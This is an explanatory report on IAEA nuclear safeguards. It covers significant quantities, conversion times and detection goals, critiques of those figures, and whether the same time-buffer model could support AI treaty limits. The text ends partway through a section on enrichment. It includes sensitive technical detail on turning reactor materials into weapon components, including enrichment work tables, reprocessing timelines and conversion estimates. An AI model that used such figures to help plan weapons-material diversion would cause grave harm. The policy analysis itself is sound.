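# Significant Quantities, Conversion Times and Timeliness Goals in Nuclear Safeguards, and Whether AI Red Lines Can Use the Same Model

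## Background: nuclear safeguards and the idea of a time buffer

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Uranium and plutonium can be used in both power stations and bombs, so IAEA inspectors look for diversion, the removal of declared material from peaceful use. The IAEA has traditionally planned inspections around three figures. The significant quantity (SQ) is the approximate amount of material that might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given form of material into finished metal weapon components if everything else were ready. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should detect a diversion of a given category of material, and it determines how often they visit.

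Some researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit what AI developers may build. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked to the history of nuclear arms control for lessons on verifying compliance. A narrower question is whether the IAEA's reasoning about quantities and times also applies to AI, so that someone could estimate how long it takes to get from a permitted model to a forbidden one and plan inspections and responses around that estimate.

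### The treaty and what it permits

Most safeguards rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in March 1970. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) describes the treaty's two classes of member. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They undertake not to help anyone else get such a device. All other members undertake never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. They also get a recognised right to civil nuclear energy and a promise of the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Every member undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

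The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but it lets them enrich uranium and separate plutonium if they declare the material and let inspectors check it. They may also withdraw material from safeguards for a submarine reactor, under an arrangement with the IAEA. A state may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Safeguards therefore apply to states that are lawfully at very different distances from having a bomb.

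How long a state would need to make a nuclear weapon depends largely on what material it holds. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, which are isotopes, or forms of one element that differ in atomic mass. Slow neutrons can split only the uranium-235, and enrichment raises its share. The IAEA classes enriched uranium as low enriched if it contains less than 20% uranium-235 and as high enriched if it contains 20% or more.

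Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but it forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Spent fuel, which is fuel removed from a reactor after use, contains plutonium mixed with intensely radioactive fission products. Separating out the plutonium takes an industrial process called reprocessing.

Direct-use material can go into a weapon without further enrichment or transmutation, which is the change of one isotope into another by nuclear reactions. It includes high enriched uranium and nearly all plutonium. Indirect-use material, such as natural or low enriched uranium, first needs one of those two steps. The plutonium in spent fuel already exists, so it counts as direct-use even though a state would have to reprocess the fuel to extract it. The IAEA's glossary puts it in a separate subcategory, irradiated direct-use material, because the radioactivity adds time and effort.

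### How the IAEA checks

Verification starts with a state's own records. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (IAEA, 1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for safeguards agreements under the NPT. It requires each state to run a national system of accounting for nuclear material and to report the results. Operators divide their plants into material balance areas, zones in which they can determine what comes in, what goes out and what is there. About once a year they take a physical inventory and compare it with their records. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". IAEA inspectors then examine the records and make their own measurements. INFCIRC/153 ranks this process, called material accountancy, first among safeguards measures.

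At most reactors, the nuclear material is in fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count and identify one by one. Plants that process powders, liquids or gases have no such items to count, so inspectors have to sample and measure the material, with some error every time.

Seals and cameras help inspectors detect tampering or removals between visits. An intact seal on a store shows that nobody has opened it since the last inspection, so inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. The IAEA booklet *IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements* (1983) described film cameras that photographed spent-fuel ponds at short intervals. An inspector who reviewed the film every two to three months could spot an unreported removal within the detection time the IAEA then set for spent fuel. Using several measures together also makes it easier to detect deception. A check of the records might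 not reveal that a state had falsified them, put dummy assemblies in place of real ones, or borrowed material from another plant for the days of an inspection, but film or measurements may still show it.

All of this concerns material that a state has declared. Until the early 1990s the IAEA concentrated on declared plants, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. The discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Baker counts several secret facilities that the older system missed, though in every case the weapons programme was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb. He found no known major failure where a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol were both in force. This record is encouraging, but it is based on very few known attempts to cheat.

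### Paragraph 28 and the numbers of 1977

Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 defines the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of ...", whether a state diverts the material for nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". The objective also includes "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

The wording came out of a negotiation in 1970 and 1971. According to Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, an earlier version aimed only to measure material unaccounted for. The negotiators chose the broader aim of detecting diversion, since cameras and seals can reveal a diversion as well as accounts can. Because the wording also covers diversion for unknown purposes, inspectors do not have to prove that missing material is on its way to a bomb. Paragraph 19 goes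 further by allowing the IAEA's Board of Governors to report a state to the United Nations Security Council when inspectors cannot verify that no diversion took place.

According to the IAEA's 1983 booklet, safeguards should deter secret diversion by making the risk of discovery high enough that a government set on nuclear weapons would prefer another route. One such route is to denounce the NPT openly, which would alert everybody. On this view, safeguards can succeed without changing a government's mind, as long as they lead it to choose a route that others can see.

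None of this tells an inspector how much is significant or how soon is timely. The job of putting figures on the words went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of outside technical experts. As Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts, SAGSI worked on the problem for several years and picked out four things that needed a number:

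- the significant quantity
- the detection time, meaning the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery
- the detection probability, the chance that inspectors would find a diversion of a given size if it happened
- the probability of a false alarm, in which the IAEA wrongly concludes that a state has broken its agreement

In 1977 SAGSI sent its estimates to the IAEA's head of safeguards. The IAEA's published SQ for plutonium, for example, was 8 kilograms. Conversion times ranged from about a week for weapon-usable metal to about a year for natural uranium, and SAGSI advised detection times of the same order. By 2001 the IAEA had timeliness goals of one month, three months and one year, depending on the category of material. According to Bytchkov and Carlson, the working rule that inspectors drew from paragraph 28 was that they should be able to detect the diversion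 of one SQ from a facility within the conversion time.

SAGSI offered its figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging their results. Cochran stresses that they were not requirements and that the IAEA accepted them on those terms. According to the IAEA booklet, nobody can deduce such parameters from physics alone because the choice also involves policy, and the goal at a particular plant has to allow for what instruments can measure and what an operator can reasonably tolerate. The 2022 glossary still lists 8 kilograms for plutonium among the values in use.

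### The buffer argument

The idea behind paragraph 28 is older than the NPT. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, an American scheme for international control of atomic energy, called for "early, unambiguous and reliable signals" that a nation was moving towards atomic warfare. Such signals help only if they arrive while there is still time to act.

A buffer is a permitted zone from which nobody can reach the forbidden state before others notice and act. A country whose only nuclear material is low enriched reactor fuel may have a buffer of months, because it would have to enrich the uranium further before making weapon components. A country with a store of plutonium metal has a buffer of days, though it too can comply fully with the NPT.

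The argument for controlling a dangerous technology in this way has five premises:

1. The agreement defines the forbidden end point.
2. Reaching the end point takes a measurable quantity of something scarce.
3. Conversion from the permitted zone to the end point takes a minimum time, and experts can estimate it.
4. Inspection can find a violation within that time.
5. A response can follow before the time runs out.

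The IAEA booklet gives scarcity as one reason governments singled out nuclear material for international safeguards. In the early years the material was rare, expensive and confined to a few countries. Its physical properties also make it much easier to detect and measure than conventional explosives, poison gas or bacteria. These conditions favour nuclear safeguards, so a good record there is weak evidence that similar safeguards would work for a technology whose main ingredient is cheap or hard to measure.

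The premises about time fit together as a sum. Suppose conversion takes at least *C* days, inspectors discover a violation at most *D* days after it begins, and other states need *R* days from discovery until they can act effectively. The buffer holds only if

*D* + *R* < *C*.

An inspection schedule that sets *D* equal to *C* meets the premise about detection but leaves no time for the response. The working rule that Bytchkov and Carlson describe permits this. Cochran similarly objects that the IAEA's times are far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from finishing a weapon.

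The second half of paragraph 28, on deterrence, gives part of the answer. A government that expects to be caught may never start, and then nobody has to stop it in time. But deterrence requires a penalty as well as detection. The IAEA conceded in 1983 that detection might not be a meaningful risk to a state that expected no effective sanctions, and that governments are very reluctant to say in advance what sanctions they would impose. The IAEA's own enforcement powers are limited to steps such as suspending a state's membership rights or ending the agency's assistance to it. Any response that stops a weapon has to come from other states, and paragraph 28 does not cover that response.

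This report tests the five premises first on nuclear material, because safeguards there have been practiced for half a century. It then tests them on AI, where the terms need some explanation.

### What an AI agreement would be about

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on large amounts of data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs use many thousands of specialised chips. Post-training is further training after the first long run, for example to make the model follow instructions, use software tools or work through hard problems at length. It can add abilities with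 a fraction of the first run's compute. The AI conversion time would be the shortest plausible time in which a prepared developer could turn a permitted model near the limit into a prohibited one, whether by post-training, a new run or some other method. Baker concentrates on the chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can visit and count. Weights are stored as a computer file, so anyone who holds them can copy them in full.

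## Significant quantity: how much material counts

The buffer argument needs a measurable quantity of something scarce, and in nuclear safeguards that quantity is the significant quantity. In its 2022 glossary the IAEA defines the SQ as "the approximate amount of nuclear material" for which nobody can exclude "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device". The values now in use are:

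| Material | Category | One SQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| High enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low enriched, natural and depleted uranium (less than 20% uranium-235) | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural uranium, or 20 t of depleted uranium) |
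| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 t of thorium |

Depleted uranium is what remains after an enrichment plant has removed much of the uranium-235. Thorium is a metal that a reactor can turn into uranium-233, another isotope usable in weapons. Plutonium that is mostly plutonium-238 has no SQ. It gives off a lot of heat and is used mainly in small power generators.

The values for enriched uranium refer only to the mass of uranium-235, so the total weight of one SQ depends on the enrichment. One SQ of high enriched uranium weighs about 27 kilograms at 93% enrichment and 125 kilograms at 20%. One SQ of ordinary power-reactor fuel, enriched to 4.5%, weighs nearly 1.7 tonnes.

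Inspectors use the SQ to decide how much checking to do at each plant. They try to do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more during the accounting period, and that nobody has secretly produced or separated direct-use material there. Ten removals of 800 grams of plutonium count the same as one removal of 8 kilograms if they all fall within that period. The IAEA calls a series of small removals "protracted diversion" and a single large one "abrupt diversion".

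### Critical masses, real weapons and legal limits

The IAEA warns readers not to confuse the SQ with a critical mass, which is a physical property: the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions. The SQ is a planning figure that includes an allowance for the material a state would unavoidably lose while converting it and making components.

A nuclear weapon can contain less material than one SQ. Writers often describe the SQ as the amount of material in one bomb or the minimum needed for one, but Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, calls both descriptions incorrect. According to Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, the Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and by the mid-1990s the US government allowed its weapons experts to acknowledge that 4 kilograms could be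 enough. Cochran and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

The SQ is not a legal limit either, and the glossary that lists the SQ values has no legal status. A state may lawfully hold thousands of SQ under safeguards, and it can break its agreement by diverting much less than one. The IAEA's definition of diversion has no minimum amount. States can ask to exempt some material from safeguards, such as gram quantities in measuring instruments, but only under separate provisions of INFCIRC/153.

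### Where the values came from

The direct-use values predate SAGSI's 1977 advice. The IAEA also called them "threshold amounts", and Cochran and Paine report that it cited a 1967 United Nations document as their source. The IAEA published the values in its first safeguards glossary in 1980. Governments were discussing numerical criteria in the late 1970s, and in October 1977 the US State Department sent out a cable on the American position. In *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*, Shea and Smith (1978) told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the cable had gone out without its clearance.

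The values are for a state making its first nuclear weapon. The IAEA acknowledged in a footnote that nuclear-weapon states had highly sophisticated techniques for using significantly less material, but it treated these as special cases that it did not need to consider.

The IAEA explained that its threshold amounts included unavoidable manufacturing losses, but that explanation did not give the size of the allowance. NRDC tried to work it out in *Technical Realities Confronting Transition to a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*. If the starting point was the 6.2 kilograms that NRDC gives for the Nagasaki bomb, adding about 30% for losses gives 8 kilograms. This derivation is inferred from the numbers and is not documented. NRDC considers 30% much too high for modern machining and says a state could recover a good part of the lost material. Recovery takes extra time, though, so some allowance is reasonable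 for a state that wants its first weapon quickly.

### The line at 20 percent

The SQ for uranium changes abruptly at an enrichment of 20%. In Cochran's example, 375 kilograms of uranium enriched to just under 20% contains about 75 kilograms of uranium-235, so it counts as one SQ of low enriched uranium.

Further enrichment would split this stock into a product with more uranium-235 and a remainder with less, known as tails. Because the total amount of each isotope stays the same, the mass of the product depends only on the starting mass and the three concentrations:

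*P* = *F* × (*x*F − *x*T) / (*x*P − *x*T)

Here *F* is the starting mass, *P* is the mass of the product, and *x*F, *x*P and *x*T are the shares of uranium-235 in the starting material, the product and the tails. Enriching 375 kilograms of uranium from 20% to 93.5%, with tails at 0.2% to 0.3%, yields between 79 and 80 kilograms of product, which contains about 74 kilograms of uranium-235. One SQ of high enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the product counts as roughly three SQ.

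The stock has tripled in SQ, even though it lost a little of its uranium-235 to the tails. The whole increase comes from the smaller SQ that applies to uranium enriched to 20% or more. At exactly 20%, 375 kilograms of uranium already counts as three SQ without further enrichment.

Under the same assumptions, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which also counts as one SQ, would yield less weapon-grade material than 375 kilograms of uranium at 19.9%. It would yield only about 41 to 51 kilograms of uranium-235 at weapon-grade enrichment, or about two SQ at most, because much more of the uranium-235 stays in the tails. The enrichment would also take far more work. A state with the natural uranium and a state with the 19.9% material each hold one SQ, although the second state is much closer to a weapon.

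The 20% line itself goes back to American export policy. In *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent nuclear experts, describes how the question arose in 1954, when the United States began to export research reactors. Higher enrichment made for better research reactors, so the US Atomic Energy Commission needed to know how high it could safely go. Its director of research, Lawrence Hafstad, advised against exporting fuel enriched above 20%. He was willing to treat uranium between 10% and 20% as having no weapons significance, but only if no country held more than a certain total. His formula for that total was

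kilograms of uranium = 2 / *C*^1.7

where *C* is the enrichment written as a fraction. The cap fell smoothly from 100 kilograms at 10% to 31 kilograms at 20%. In the IAEA's table, one SQ is 750 kilograms at 10% and about 375 kilograms just below 20%. Hafstad was limiting what a country could own and the IAEA is planning what inspectors should detect, so the figures are not directly comparable, but his were far more cautious.

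The early exports followed Hafstad's advice. The United States later dropped the cap on quantity, but the IAEA still uses 20% enrichment as the boundary between direct-use and indirect-use uranium. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union ignored the 20% limit and exported research reactors with weapon-grade fuel to about forty countries. The United States returned to the limit for new exports after India's nuclear test in 1974. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States and Russia worked to convert the old reactors to fuel enriched to 19.75%.

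That last figure illustrates how a threshold affects behaviour. Reactor designers benefit from higher enrichment, so they choose fuel as close to the threshold as they can. Many designs for small modular reactors now use high-assay low enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 10% and 20%. In June 2024, Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that uranium enriched above about 12% could be used in a practical weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) presented this as a challenge to the common assumption that such fuel cannot go directly into a weapon. If the analysis is right, some of the material that the IAEA classifies as indirect-use should be classified as direct-use.

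The US government has not accepted that conclusion, but it has agreed to look into it. In January 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration responded that it had regularly evaluated the risks of HALEU, in largely classified reports, and was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies. Its administrator, Jill Hruby, named the type of reactor and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel as important factors in the risk, and a rule based on enrichment alone covers only one of these.

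Any single threshold on a continuous scale will separate materials that are almost identical, but everyone can see which side a batch is on. A sliding scale like Hafstad's avoids the jump but is harder to explain and negotiate. The drafters of a limit on training compute would face the same choice. With a fixed threshold, inspectors need to monitor how much material is just below it as well as how much has crossed it.

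### The case for an eightfold reduction

In August 1994, after German police had seized several batches of smuggled nuclear material, Cochran and Paine wrote to Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general. They asked him to cut the direct-use values by a factor of about eight, to 1 kilogram each for plutonium and uranium-233, and 3 kilograms for uranium-235 in high enriched uranium.

Cochran and Paine argued mainly that the existing values were technically wrong. American designers had known since around 1950 how to build weapons with much less material, and by the 1990s the key ideas were in the open literature. The IAEA had set these methods aside as special techniques of the nuclear-weapon states, but Cochran and Paine thought they were within reach of many other countries, such as Japan and Germany, which had advanced nuclear industries and were under safeguards. Since the same SQ applies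 to every state, they wanted it to reflect what a capable state could do.

They also argued that the SQ should be lower than the minimum needed for a weapon, because a state could take a little material from each of several plants and combine it. Inspectors would miss this if their goal at each plant were only to detect the loss of a full weapon's worth.

American domestic rules also supported them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies its strictest security to a "formula quantity", which is 5,000 grams or more on a weighted count. Each gram of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium counts as one gram, and each gram of plutonium or uranium-233 counts as 2.5. The US Department of Energy had a similar system that also accounted for the material's form.

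| Threshold, as of 1995 | Plutonium | Uranium-233 | Uranium-235 in high enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 8 kg | 25 kg |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, strictest security | 2 kg | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| Department of Energy, strictest security, metal and similar forms | 2 kg | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| Department of Energy, strictest security, other high-grade forms | 6 kg | 6 kg | 20 kg |
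| Cochran and Paine's proposed SQ | 1 kg | 1 kg | 3 kg |

The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because the American security rules protect material against theft, while IAEA safeguards are meant to detect diversion by a government that controls the plant and its guards. Moore similarly explains that the Department of Energy, whose own "SQ" for plutonium is 4 kilograms, uses different numbers because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

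Cochran and Paine used a simplified plutonium fuel plant to show what a lower SQ would change in practice. About 15 kilograms of plutonium collects inside the equipment each year, and the operators can measure this residue to within 10%. The uncertainty therefore grows by 1.5 kilograms a year and takes about five years to approach the current SQ of 8 kilograms. If the SQ were 1 kilogram, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and the IAEA would have to ask the operators to shut down the plant and clean it out four years sooner.

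Other critics have since argued that the values are inconsistent with one another, so inspectors watch some materials too loosely and others too tightly for the risk they pose. The treatment of low enriched uranium is the clearest case, but there are others. The 8-kilogram value applies to plutonium of almost any isotopic mix but stops applying once plutonium-238 reaches 80%. Neptunium and americium, two elements that form in reactor fuel, have no SQ in the table, even though the IAEA runs a separate monitoring scheme for them because states could accumulate them in separated form.

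### Why the values have not changed

The IAEA has reconsidered the SQ more than once. In September 1994, Bruno Pellaud, its deputy director general for safeguards, answered Cochran and Paine in a letter that they reprinted with their report. He agreed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old, but wrote that in each review since then the IAEA had weighed the masses, the isotopic composition, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had found insufficient reason for a change.

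Pellaud also objected to treating the SQ as a cut-off. Inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, so they could still notice a removal of 4 kilograms. This argument is strong for plants where the material comes in countable items. Figures that Cochran cites imply that one spent fuel assembly from a common type of power reactor contains about 5 kilograms of plutonium, which is less than one SQ. An inspector who counts the assemblies in a pond can notice that one is missing. The argument is weaker for plants that handle powders and liquids, where measurement error can hide a small diversion.

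David Kyd, the IAEA's spokesman at the time, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks." According to Kyd, the IAEA's 121 members preferred the higher values partly because of the cost. The agency was spending $68 million a year on inspections, with 200 inspectors for about 1,000 plants, and he thought that spending could easily double if the agency had to account for smaller losses.

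Three decades later, Moore gives the same explanation. He estimates that cutting the plutonium value from 8 to 4 kilograms would require inspections about twice as often, which makes any change politically charged for an agency that is chronically short of money. His estimate and Kyd's are both rough, and neither is based on a published costing. Some of the extra work would come from small stores that inspectors now visit less often, because two or three of them together could add up to one new, smaller SQ.

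Outside experts disagreed about whether to lower the standard and by how much. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, thought the plutonium value should be 4 kilograms at most and perhaps somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos, opposed the change. He accepted that sophisticated designers could manage with less material but doubted that terrorist groups could, and he called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". His doubt about terrorists is only a limited objection to Cochran and Paine's argument, because they were also concerned about capable states, and safeguards are aimed at states.

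The nuclear industry's objections were more practical. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American subsidiary of a British reprocessing company, told the *New York Times* that companies would have to refit all their plants to measure smaller quantities, at a cost that nobody would pay. She suspected that the real aim was to shut down reprocessing. Cochran openly held that the world would be better off without weapon-usable material in commerce. He replied that countries that insist on using it should accept safeguards that can protect it.

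Measurement is a constraint, whatever the motives on either side. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants even with the SQ at 8 kilograms, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. With an SQ of 1 kilogram, the IAEA would have missed its goals by a much wider margin unless governments were prepared to close or rebuild the plants. Most member states have treated this as a reason to keep the SQ at 8 kilograms, though Cochran and Paine would question the plants instead.

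Pellaud wrote in 1994 that the IAEA was studying changes to the SQ as part of a wider reform. The reform led to the Additional Protocol, but the SQ values did not change. Newer safeguards methods now use them too. The IAEA analyses the routes by which each state could acquire one SQ of weapon-usable metal, and it can set targets for the probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given period. Changing the values would therefore affect these analyses and targets as well as the inspection schedules. Cochran notes that it could also change the estimated conversion times.

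## Conversion time: how long material takes to become weapon components

The buffer condition, *D* + *R* < *C*, needs a value for *C*, the conversion time. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA measures this from the material's starting form to "the metallic components of a nuclear explosive device", and gives estimates for four groups of material:

| Starting material | Main work left | Conversion time |
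|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | Shaping the components | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as pure compounds, in mixed oxide or in scrap | Purifying where necessary, making metal, shaping | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Reprocessing, making metal, shaping | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment; thorium | Enrichment, or a period in a reactor followed by reprocessing; then making metal and shaping | 3–12 months |

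The IAEA's own table lists only the materials and the times. The middle column, added here, describes the remaining work in general terms. Differences in that work account for most of the differences in time between the rows.

Metal has the shortest conversion time because a state only has to shape it. A state first has to turn a pure compound, such as an oxide, into metal. With mixed oxide, a reactor fuel that blends plutonium and uranium oxides, it also has to separate the plutonium from the uranium, and with scrap it has to remove impurities. According to the IAEA, no single factor explains the range of one to three weeks, but pure compounds tend to be at the lower end and mixtures and scrap at the upper end.

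Operators must first reprocess irradiated fuel, working behind heavy shielding. The fuel's radioactivity declines with time. Cochran notes that operators normally let power-reactor fuel cool for at least 180 days before reprocessing. But the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, processed its first reactor fuel after only 32 to 50 days. The table has one range for all irradiated fuel, however long it has cooled.

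The materials in the last row vary the most, since natural uranium needs much more enrichment than low enriched uranium, and thorium needs time in a reactor instead. This is also the only row that has changed since the IAEA published SAGSI's estimates in its *Bulletin* in 1980. The estimate was then "order of one year", and by the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA had changed it to 3–12 months.

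### A fully prepared state

The estimates are for a state that has already done everything it can do without the diverted material. The IAEA assumes that:

- all the conversion and manufacturing plants the state needs already exist
- the state has tested its processes, for example by making dummy components from substitute materials
- it has made, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device

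Conversion time also excludes the time needed to transport the diverted material to the conversion plant, assemble the device and do anything after that.

The assumptions and exclusions all shorten the estimate. A state without a reprocessing plant would have to build one, and a state with finished components would still have to assemble the weapon. The table therefore gives estimates of the shortest conversion time for a fully prepared state. In 1980 the IAEA included this in the definition, which then read "minimum time required". The table can't be used to forecast when a country with a given material will have a bomb.

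The IAEA gave some of the reasoning in its 2001 glossary. It assumed that a state would divert material as part of a planned sequence of actions, chosen to give it a high chance of making at least one device before anyone found out. Such a state would prepare everything else first and divert the declared material last, because inspectors watch that material most closely.

Inspectors have few ways to show that a state has not made such preparations. Dummy components contain no nuclear material, so they never appear in the accounts. Allison and Herzog observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that a state can carry out the final stages of weapon-making in small laboratories or at scattered sites. Enrichment and reprocessing are easier to spot because they release detectable traces or need large installations, but states have hidden these too. Henry Sokolski's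 preface to *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004) lists the enrichment programmes of Iraq, North Korea and Libya among those that IAEA inspectors missed.

The IAEA built this caution into its Safeguards Criteria, a set of rules from around 1990 for how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of plant. The IAEA says the rules are based on the premise that the capabilities for conversion cannot be ruled out in any state, "regardless of State-specific factors". A country with one research reactor therefore gets the same conversion times as a country with a large nuclear industry. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA had made the three assumptions only for states where it had not yet concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

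Treating all states alike is cautious and avoids accusing anyone, but the result can be wrong for a particular country. In June 2025, air strikes heavily damaged Iran's declared uranium conversion plant at Esfahan. Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes, reasoned that Iran would probably use its stock of enriched uranium gas if it rushed to build a weapon. To use uranium that was not yet in gas form, Iran would have to build a new conversion plant or open a secret one, which would increase the risk of discovery. The table gives the same conversion time for Iran's natural uranium, 3–12 months, before and after the strikes.

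### Checking the estimate for metal against 1945

Cochran tested the 7–10 day range against the bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The case fits the IAEA's assumptions well because the Americans had assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts before they had all the high enriched uranium they needed.

A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, sent the uranium in batches of a few kilograms to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Cochran estimates that by 14 July Oak Ridge had produced about 67 kilograms, only 3 kilograms more than went into the bomb. Allowing for some losses, he thinks it unlikely that there was enough uranium before that date. Shipments took about two days, so the last of the metal would have reached Los Alamos around 16 July. The last finished components left by air on the morning of 26 July, so Los Alamos made them in nine days or less.

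This result depends heavily on the allowance for losses. Oak Ridge produced about 22 kilograms in the six weeks to 28 July, or roughly half a kilogram a day. If there had been no losses, it would have reached the required total almost six days earlier, and the upper limit would be about 15 days.

The comparison also covers only the last few components, and Los Alamos had been receiving the metal for about a year. But the Hiroshima bomb used more than one SQ, and Cochran thinks a state working with one SQ would have only one or two components to make. The case supports an estimate of a week or two but is too rough to confirm 7–10 days.

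The definition would not count the two days of transport to Los Alamos or the eleven days between the departure of the last components and the attack.

For pure compounds and mixtures, Cochran accepts one week as a reasonable lower end of the range, since turning a compound into metal adds little time. He considers the upper end, three weeks, "unnecessarily generous". He thinks a small shielded facility could turn a few SQ of plutonium compounds into metal within a few days.

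### Spent fuel and hastily built plants

The assumption that all the plants exist is stronger for spent fuel, because it implies that a state could have a secret reprocessing plant. How reasonable that is depends partly on how quickly a state could build one.

In August 1977, a memorandum from Oak Ridge National Laboratory outlined a simple plant that a state could build quickly. According to the summary that Cochran quotes, the plant could start operating four to six months after construction began and would produce its first 10 kilograms of plutonium metal about a week later. A Sandia Laboratories study estimated about eight months of preparation before the first kilograms.

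The memorandum caused enough concern that the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed it. GAO's *Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978) found that many countries without nuclear weapons could build such a plant given unlimited time. Experts disagreed widely about how fast they could do it. GAO judged that four to six months was "not highly probable" but "credible under some circumstances". The government agencies involved expected a substantial risk of detection, but GAO had limited access to information on this point and noted that detection efforts also had limits.

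Conversion time excludes construction time, so these studies do not directly test the 1–3 month range. But they suggest that the assumption behind it is reasonable for a capable state, which might need less than a year to build a crude plant and could do so before diverting any material.

Once the plant was running, 1–3 months might be too long an estimate. On the Oak Ridge figures, a state would have more than one SQ of plutonium metal after about a week of operation. Adding the IAEA's 7–10 days for shaping brings the total to 14–17 days. Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard reached a similar conclusion. According to Sokolski's preface to their report, they found that a state that seized spent fuel from a power reactor could make its first bomb within weeks. However, the Oak Ridge figures come from a conceptual design, and a plant built in a hurry might not run so smoothly. Cochran himself accepts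 1–3 months as adequate for a state with no reprocessing plant of its own.

He objects to using that range for a state such as Japan, which has a declared reprocessing plant under safeguards. The table already assumes that every state has the plants it needs, but a state with a declared plant can also reprocess spent fuel lawfully, so it can finish the slowest stage before it breaks any rule. If it then diverts some of the separated plutonium, it starts from an unirradiated compound, for which the conversion time in the table is 1–3 weeks.

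The IAEA already puts separated plutonium in the 1–3 week row. Cochran wants to apply the same conversion time to spent fuel in any state with a pilot-scale or larger reprocessing plant. His case depends on measurement error being large enough for the state to take plutonium from the plant without inspectors noticing. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of power-reactor fuel a year separates about 800 kilograms of plutonium. Cochran puts the typical material unaccounted for at 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium that passes through, or 4 to 8 kilograms a year, which is half to one SQ. His argument would be weaker if inspectors could detect smaller losses, or if cameras and other measures revealed the removal.

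### Why reactor fuel is a head start

For uranium below 20% enrichment, the conversion time depends mostly on how much more enrichment the material needs. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU), and an enrichment plant's capacity in SWU per year. Cochran calculated the work needed to produce 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93.5%. That amount of uranium is slightly less than one SQ, since the IAEA counts only the uranium-235.

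| Starting uranium | Uranium-235 left in the tails | Starting uranium needed | Work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 0.25% | 5.1 tonnes | 5,422 SWU |
| Natural, 0.711% | 0.5% | 11.0 tonnes | 4,021 SWU |
| Reactor fuel, 4% | 0.25% | 0.6 tonnes | 1,769 SWU |
| Reactor fuel, 4% | 2% | 1.1 tonnes | 894 SWU |

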